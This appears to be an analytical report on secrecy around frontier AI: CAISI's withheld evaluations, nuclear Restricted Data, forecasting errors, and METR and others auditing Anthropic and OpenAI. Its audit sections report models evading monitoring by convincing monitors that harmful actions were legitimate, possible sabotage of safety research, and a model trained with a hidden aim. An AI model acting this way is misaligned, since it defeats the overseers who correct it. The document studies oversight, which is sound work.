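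The emails on the list begin on 25 June, so the government was apparently treating at least one model as covered five weeks before it finished the framework. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list doesn't name the model, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November. Protect Democracy seems unlikely to win, since disclosure suits involving national security rarely succeed.

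### What the testing center published

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later refused Protect Democracy's request. The center was expected to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

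NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of three models released after the June instruction: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from its rival Moonshot. It also includes newer draft guidance, open for public comment until February 2027, but no assessment of any model released after mid-August. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it reported on 8 November that the center had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026)).

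All three of those models are Chinese, but so were the models in the center's best-known earlier reports, so this is weak evidence that the White House had banned reports on American ones. The center had published few of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May. In late 2024, under its former name, it did publish a joint test with its British counterpart of a then-unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never promised the public anything. Most of what the public seemed to lose in June had therefore never been public.

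The reports themselves give better evidence of a change. In September, CAISI (2025) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and reported on censorship. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is longer and in some ways better, with error margins, a description of every test, and separate results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. But it has no section on censorship. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about this in August, because CAISI was supposed to study it under the administration's own AI plan. Khanna (2026) also asked why officials had blocked reports. There is no obvious security reason to hide whether a Chinese model repeats the Chinese government's views.

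The GLM-5.2 report did include scores for named American models, as a comparison:

| Test (higher is better) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

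By these numbers, Mythos Preview was far ahead at turning a known flaw into a working attack and slightly behind GPT-5.5 at puzzles. Both sides of the spring's argument about whether it was special could therefore have been right about different tests.

The next report, the UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026), was much vaguer because it mostly combined the American models into unnamed averages. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. If there were two such models, both might have reached about 28 steps, or one might have finished every time while the other got stuck at step 25. Readers can't tell from the average which happened, though the difference matters a great deal for judging the danger.

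The center now reveals the most about models that outsiders can test, such as GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. Public results would be most useful for the American models, because the center measured their hacking ability with some of the safeguards switched off, which outsiders can't do.

Secrecy may not be the only reason for the center's silence, since instability and a small budget could also lead it to publish less. The White House removed one director after four days in April, the next resigned in July, and the center still had no permanent head in November. Its budget is $10 million a year. By November it had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

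### What Britain publishes

The British government has done similar testing and published more about it. The AI Security Institute released detailed results for Mythos Preview in April, while the public still had no access to the model. In July the institute compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before it. CAISI had already matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

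Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts CAISI, which the White House has been able to sideline, with the British institute, which is its government's main office for overseeing leading AI models. The British institute also has about eight times as much money. But it depends on American companies for access, and the June directive temporarily cut it off from Mythos 5. Conner says the framework's secrecy leaves open whether it bars sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, outsiders could lose their best official source on American models, the British institute.

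### Should the benchmark be secret?

The government has good reasons to hide the tasks. Merve Hickok, who opposes the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If any of the tasks use unfixed flaws, publishing them would reveal those flaws to attackers. A developer could also train a model on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless.

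These reasons apply much less to the scores. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives results from several tests whose contents the center keeps private, so an agency can publish a score without revealing the questions. Attackers might still use a score to choose which model to steal or misuse. But the government published Kimi K3's scores only days before Moonshot was due to release the weights publicly, so it can't think hacking scores are always too dangerous to publish.

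Keeping the threshold secret is harder to judge. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it and avoid the review. But the order lets the NSA share assessments with developers, so the companies best placed to cheat may learn roughly where the threshold is, while smaller companies, academics and journalists won't. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that Europe took the opposite approach and made public the criteria its AI Act uses to sort systems by risk.

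The critics' best argument is that secrecy can hide mistakes. According to Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. If the NSA set the threshold too high, dangerous models would pass and outsiders could not identify the error. RAND's analysts likewise could not identify errors in missile estimates they weren't allowed to see.

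Some of the demand for openness comes from the president's party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking it to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Budd supported a role for the NSA, but argued that other researchers benefit from published findings and that businesses had learned from them about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

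If the government withholds its results for every American model, then, as with Restricted Data, outsiders can't infer anything about how dangerous a particular model is from the absence of a result.

Outsiders may still be able to work out roughly where the threshold is. There should be visible signs that a model is covered, such as an early release to a few infrastructure companies. If outsiders learned that a model scoring 57 on a public hacking test was covered and one scoring 38 wasn't, the threshold would probably lie somewhere between those abilities, though the NSA's test may measure something different. This method would work better if the British institute kept publishing scores for named models.

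### Can a chatbot's answer be a nuclear secret?

Tests of what AI models know about nuclear weapons fall under an older and stricter law. Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The NSA can classify its own scores for a Claude model, but it can't classify a hacking test that Anthropic designs and runs. Restricted Data, the legal category that covers secret nuclear weapons information, has no such limit. It is classified from the moment it is created, even if a private company creates it.

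Classification limits what a company can learn from the government's tests of its model. Even confirming that a design detail is correct may reveal Restricted Data, so a physicist at the NNSA, which oversees nuclear weapons, can't mark the model's answers and send them back. Anthropic therefore got a list of warning signs instead of marked answers.

Officials might be able to release an overall score, such as 12 right answers out of 20, because it would reveal much less than the marked answers. But a high score could lead someone trying to build a nuclear bomb to trust a chatbot's advice that they can't easily check. A hacker can check the advice by running the code, so the case for hiding scores is stronger for nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks.

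The wording of the law suggests that a model's output can be Restricted Data, because the definition in the 1946 Act made no exception based on who or what produced the data. If a private person's idea can be born secret, a chatbot's output presumably can be too.

Applying the rule this way is problematic because courts have never fully tested it, even for human authors, and because a model trained on public documents may only be repeating them. Still, officials can sometimes classify a combination of facts that are each public, and language models are good at combining scattered facts. Howard Morland did this without a model for his 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb.

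Models also make things up and state them confidently. A wrong bomb design may not contain any real secret, but the government can't say which designs are wrong without helping people find the right one. A user who received such a design couldn't know whether they possessed Restricted Data. They would be unlikely to face the Act's heaviest penalties, which require intent to injure the United States. A program has no intent in the legal sense, so prosecutors would have to look at what the user or the company knew.

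If a model can reliably produce Restricted Data, the government could argue that the weights themselves contain it. The company might then have no right to possess its own model, and publishing the weights could be a serious crime. That would give developers a strong reason not to examine closely what their models can reveal about nuclear weapons.

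## How much of the error in outside AI forecasts comes from secrecy?

Enough AI forecasts have now passed their target dates that we can check how accurate outsiders were and, more roughly, why they were wrong. Most of the wrong forecasts underestimated progress, some by several years. A company's best internal model is usually only three to six months ahead of its public one, so secrecy could explain an error of a few months, but it can't easily explain one of five years.

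### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists. It asked 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 38 of them now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

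| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are not four independent mistakes, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

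The institute's next big study of AI, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about biological risk. It asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test (*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*).

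This error was important by the experts' own estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. The 0.3% figure was therefore already out of date when it was published.

A more optimistic crowd did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, forecast the best scores AI models would have achieved by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were almost as close on a test of machine-learning research. But they expected 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, and the best model got 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would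 raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", and OpenAI did raise it.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The writer Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, scored some of its forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. The best model had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 94% isn't strictly comparable, because a June 2026 update, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, but the forecast would have been too low even without the update.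 Todd's forecast of 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was also above the panel's average, and models reached 53% a year early.

The biggest misses were about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems of which people had solved one in 25 years. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reported that experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. AI solved one, about the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids, in September 2026. Some of LEAP's low forecasts reflected the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the panel probably doubted AI itself a bit less than the 10% suggests.

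LEAP forecasters have since become slightly more bullish on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040 rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. In the most recent wave with published results on risk, from May and June 2026, experts thought a major AI-driven harm was more likely than not by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). That forecast can't be scored yet, and a good record on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the coming century would be.

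### A fear that ran too high

Passing a written test on virology is different from doing virology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do the work in a real laboratory. The study randomly split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a group of 77 with the internet and the leading AI models, whose safety classifiers were switched off, and a group of 76 with only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups tried, without human guidance, to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

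Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and it got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

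Experts had expected far more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them:

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. The trial is weaker evidence than the table suggests that the forecasters greatly overestimated AI's help. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the 27% forecast was too high. But the forecasters also expected AI to roughly double the success rate, and a doubling is still within the trial's plausible range. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting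 a doubling of the odds.

Over the eight weeks, participants using AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

The trial provides little evidence about later models. Participants did most of the work before GPT-5 came out, six weeks in, and had only four hours of training in how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, whom AI might help more. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of AI users to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11%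 in 2030. Those are small increases, and forecasters as a profession have repeatedly underestimated AI, though this group had just overestimated it on this subject.

OpenAI's "high" rating contradicts the trial less than it seems to. Companies' tests in 2025 couldn't rule out that models would help novices, so a high rating partly reflects caution. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate of what models could do, but forecasters may have underestimated OpenAI's caution more than the models' abilities.

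### What caused the misses?

These forecasts include twelve clear misses about what AI can do, not counting near misses or questions about revenue or public opinion. The table groups the twelve misses by most likely cause and gives a range for how many could reasonably belong in each group.

| Cause | Misses | Number | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The result existed, but outsiders couldn't see it | MMLU; METR's time horizon | 2 | 0–7 |
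| The evidence was public, or the model was announced, but nobody had measured or noticed it | Virology test; Cybench; LEAP on FrontierMath; LiveCodeBench Pro | 4 | 1–5 |
| Nobody knew, including the developers | MATH; QuALITY; Olympiad; OpenAI's risk rating; the novice trial | 5 | 3–7 |
| People saw the evidence and didn't believe it | Millennium Prize problem | 1 | 0–3 |

The clearest case of error from secrecy is the forecast of METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. LEAP asked experts about it from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when the published record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since before its announcement in April. Anyone with access could have seen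 that the model was well ahead. It is less certain that anyone had worked out the exact figure by 20 April, so this miss could also belong in the second group.

MMLU is a weaker case. OpenAI already had GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and the model set a new record on MMLU when it came out the following March. If GPT-4's internal scores would have corrected the MATH and QuALITY forecasts as well, secrecy would explain three of the four misses from 2022. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it only in April 2025, and OpenAI may have known how good the model was at virology before then. The models that beat LEAP's forecasts at the end of 2025 may also have existed when the panel answered that August. Including all these cases could bring the first group to seven.

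Forecasts of published scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, were too low. Some forecasters didn't extend the public trend. Others expected labs to hide high scores to avoid scrutiny, but the labs published them. This second group was wrong because it expected more secrecy than there was.

### When the test is public

ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast scores can rise when everyone can see the test. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched this set of small interactive games in March 2026, humans could solve all of them and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In two posts that November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. Astra got 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

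If internal models are three to six months ahead of public ones, the models that scored 70% probably didn't exist in March, at least not in finished form. A forecaster with full access to every lab that month would have seen better prototypes, but not a score of 70%. Public results on the previous version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, were a better clue. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on it, and eighteen months later Astra scored 95.8%.

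It is harder to tell whether anyone predicted the jump. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) covered only the winner of a prize competition on ARC-AGI-2, so it isn't enough to tell. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not one of the twelve misses.

The disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters is easier to score. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Both could consult the institute's public leaderboard. In July 2026, less than a year later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A team of professionals still beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus that summer, but by a margin that could easily be chance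 (Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Cowen appears to have been right without any secret information that Silver lacked.

### Did company insiders do better?

If inside knowledge helps a lot, company leaders should have forecast better than LEAP. Few of them make predictions precise enough to score.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk (xAI), late 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
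| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | DeepMind and its partners "close to solving" a Millennium problem, within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI solved it after 20 months |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Still open |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A detailed scenario of very fast progress | Progress at 70–90% of the predicted speed |

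Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Musk's and Amodei's predictions. Musk's was too bold, since ordinary people could still beat every leading model at the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026. *AI 2027* is also relevant because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024. In December 2025 the team's new model put one important step, the full automation of coding, three to five years later than the old one had (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

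Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever AI leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. They do tend to predict progress too early, but this bias is smaller than outsiders' bias toward predicting it too late. Hassabis's forecast of one achievement was off by about two months, while LEAP's experts gave the same achievement only a 10% chance by 2027.

Secrets may not explain the leaders' accuracy. Leaders have reasons to sound optimistic, and when progress is fast, a habitual optimist will score well without inside knowledge. The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey were optimists too, and they got FrontierMath almost exactly right from public data. Hassabis was talking about his own company's project, but a rival got there first, so it isn't clear that his inside knowledge made him nearly right. A fairer test would compare leaders with equally optimistic outsiders on the same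 questions, over a period that included some disappointments.

### Is secrecy only a minor cause?

The main reason to think secrecy explains little of the error is that the errors are so large. Six months of extra knowledge would have done little to help virology experts who were off by more than five years, or AI researchers who were off by 28 years on the Millennium problems. Forecasters also failed to use the information they had. In the 2022 tournament, individuals couldn't beat a simple formula that continued the current trend, although many of the questions were about slow changes or rare events, which such a formula predicts easily. People also make errors this large on subjects where there is little secrecy. The same superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

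This argument is mostly right about long-range forecasts, but it underestimates the effect of secrecy in two ways. Hiding a few months of results can shift a forecast by years if those results would have changed the trend that forecasters extend. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the recent speed-up would last. Seeing the labs' next results would have helped him decide.

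Secrecy also makes true claims hard to believe. LEAP's more optimistic forecasters often cited Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while the pessimists mostly ignored it or dismissed corporate statements. The pessimists had some reason to, since DeepMind hadn't shown the work behind it. If we include this miss and the Cybench miss, where forecasters expected labs to hide their scores, secrecy or the suspicion of it played some part in four of the twelve misses instead of two.

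The twelve are also a skewed sample, because people can only score a forecast once the answer is public. Nobody could score a forecast of how many classified systems Mythos could break into, or how many novices a company's internal trial had helped, while the result stayed secret. Secrecy probably adds the most error to forecasts on questions like these.

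## Can auditors with confidential access inform the public?

When the holder of classified or confidential evidence won't publish it, a cleared auditor, an independent reviewer who is allowed to see it, can sometimes report conclusions to the public. Cleared auditors have at least twice changed what the public knew about American nuclear warheads, once with bad news and once with good. In late 2026 the leading AI companies began letting similar reviewers into their offices.

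### Two reviews of American warheads

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the safety of the American nuclear arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel, which included John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. All three had advised the government for years, and they could see warhead designs and the laboratories' secret calculations.

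The panel published an unclassified report that December. Faster computers had let the laboratories simulate accidents in three dimensions, and these simulations showed that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than their designers had believed. Only about a quarter of the stockpile contained insensitive high explosive, which a crash or fire is very unlikely to set off. The panel was especially worried about the W88, a new submarine warhead, because it used the more sensitive explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could also detonate.

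The results were mixed. In 1992 Congress limited nuclear testing but allowed a few more tests, mostly to make warheads safer. But the Navy never replaced the sensitive explosive in the W88 with the safer kind. The panel could tell the public about the problem but could not make anyone fix it.

The second review concerned plutonium cores, known as pits, whose radioactive decay slowly damages them. Officials had assumed that a pit lasted 45 to 60 years, in which case the United States would soon need a large new factory to replace them. In 2006 the NNSA had JASON check new studies of ageing by the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the government on secret matters since 1960. It concluded that most types of pit would last more than 100 years, and that there were ways to deal with the problems in the rest.

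The NNSA released a short unclassified version that November and kept the detailed data secret. The finding weakened the case for the factory, and for a new warhead that officials had promoted partly as insurance against ageing. Congress cut off the warhead's funding about a year later, though it had other objections too. Congress later required the capacity to make 80 pits a year, and in 2019 JASON itself urged the government to restart production as quickly as possible.

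Both groups published a reason for their verdict, which experts without clearances could then dispute. The Drell panel worked for Congress, so the weapons agencies couldn't cancel it. JASON worked for the NNSA, which could have withheld the group's finding. The finding is easier to believe because the NNSA released it even though it undercut the agency's own plans.

### The AI agreements of late 2026

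Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company wanted evaluators to see its confidential safety evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement that gives six METR staff desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand the removal of information in categories fixed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR can tell readers how much access it had. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

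Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are tighter than Anthropic's, as the two best-documented pilots show:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
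| Access | Close to that of the company's risk team, but normally no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Questions | Risk levels, incidents and how the safeguards work | Four agreed questions about whether models subvert human control | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
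| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports | A public report, with nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Fixed categories | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR has a separate and narrower job at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is probably right as far as informing outsiders is concerned.

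The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging term. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will study at least one such model, but the public will hear only about models that OpenAI has released, which other researchers can already test at least partly. The unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they may influence OpenAI's decisions without informing the public.

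Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. METR took no money for its assessment at Anthropic that autumn, but it got free use of the company's models. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate its models. Anthropic says a pooled fund or the government should pay in the long run, but 春夏冬 points out that neither kind of funding exists yet.

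All of these agreements are voluntary, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law of its kind. Developers covered by the law can't opt out after an awkward finding, as they could by declining to renew a pilot. But the legal duty alone doesn't guarantee that the auditor will see internal models, choose its own questions or tell the public much. On those points, a weak compulsory audit could easily be worse than METR's voluntary one.

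### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic produced an internal report on the risks from its models and published a redacted version. One section argued that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms, using only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication on 20 October.

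They agreed that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Such a verdict goes out of date quickly because it provides little evidence about the next, more capable model. This one was already three months old when METR published it.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that the report's methods would have detected a high risk if there had been one. To estimate how well models could evade its internal monitoring, Anthropic had tested how well they could hide what they were doing. The test did not cover some ways of evading monitoring, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. 春夏冬 reports that models later did this in real incidents. Some of the incidents also fitted a type of misalignment that Anthropic's report had argued was unlikely.

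Unlike the public version, the internal report gave examples of worrying behaviour by earlier models and described how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought that models were more likely to sabotage safety research by two of the routes Anthropic had considered, and that the monitoring was weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

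So a careful outsider who read only the public version would have worried too little. After the review, that outsider knew to worry more, but not how much more. Even this is useful, and the outsider could not have inferred it from the redactions, because companies also redact reassuring details.

METR's next project at Anthropic was larger, and Anthropic redacted much more of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the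 true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public could read that estimate but not most of what supported it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, it could redact anything non-public. That is much broader than the fixed categories of redaction it announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier.

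Even so, METR could show where Anthropic's public account was more definite than its private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

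The American intelligence estimate on Iraq in 2002 also lost caveats between its secret and public versions, on a far larger scale. The public waited almost two years for a Senate committee to compare those versions, while METR compared Anthropic's in about three months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

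### How much is a clean verdict worth?

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and an auditor then clears it. The outsider should worry less, but how much less depends on how often the auditor clears dangerous models by mistake.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an auditor clears 90% of the safe models and 40% of the dangerous ones. The auditor clears 720 safe models and 80 dangerous ones, so a cleared model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before the audit. With a better auditor, who clears only 10% of dangerous models, 20 of the 740 cleared models would be dangerous, or about 3%.

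| Share of dangerous models cleared | Risk if the auditor clears the model | Risk if the auditor refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% | 69% |
| 40% | 10% | 60% |
| 70% | 16% | 43% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

The auditor in the last row clears safe and dangerous models equally often, so the verdict is worthless, however much access the auditor had.

A verdict alone doesn't tell outsiders which row applies. METR's doubts about method help, because they suggest that a dangerous model might well get a "low risk" verdict in a report like Anthropic's. A reader who put the chance of that at 70% would lower their estimate that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 16% based on Anthropic's report alone. METR's agreement is a reason to lower the estimate further, since its reviewers also relied on their own view of what the models could do.

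METR's record doesn't settle the question either. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) again accepted that the risk from automated research was very low, but again found the company's evidence inadequate to show it. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An auditor could have this record so far because the risk really was low each time, or because it was unwilling ever to reject the company's conclusion.

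The direct way to test auditors is to give them a model with a known fault. Anthropic tried this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Four teams and one fault are far too few to estimate an error rate, but if companies and auditors repeated the exercise regularly, outsiders would have better evidence of an auditor's reliability than its reputation.

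Letting companies veto publication of an auditor's findings harms the public when those findings are bad. Suppose the auditor who clears 40% of dangerous models examines half of the 1,000, outsiders don't know which half, and companies block publication of every failed audit. The public then hears nothing about 500 unaudited models, 100 of them dangerous, and 100 failed models, 60 of them dangerous. An outsider should put the risk for any of these models at 160 in 600, or about 27%. If the auditor could publish, the outsider would know that the failed models carried a risk of 60%. Outsiders face the same problem when they don't know whether a lab has tested its model, and the same partial solution applies, which is to announce every audit before it starts.

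### How an audit can go wrong

The most common complaint is that the auditors depend on the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

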